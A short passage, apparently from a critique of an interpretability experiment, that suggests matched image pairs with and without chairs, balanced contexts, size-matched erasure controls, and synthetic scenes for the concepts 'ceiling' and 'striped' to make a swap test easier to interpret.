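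The same pairs would make the swap test easier to interpret. Each context would contain equally many images with and without a chair, so a residual that pushed a whole context towards one answer would not improve accuracy. To control for traces of the editing, the researchers should also erase regions of the same size that contain no chair. For "ceiling" or "striped", which are hard to erase cleanly, they could use computer-generated scenes and change only one surface.
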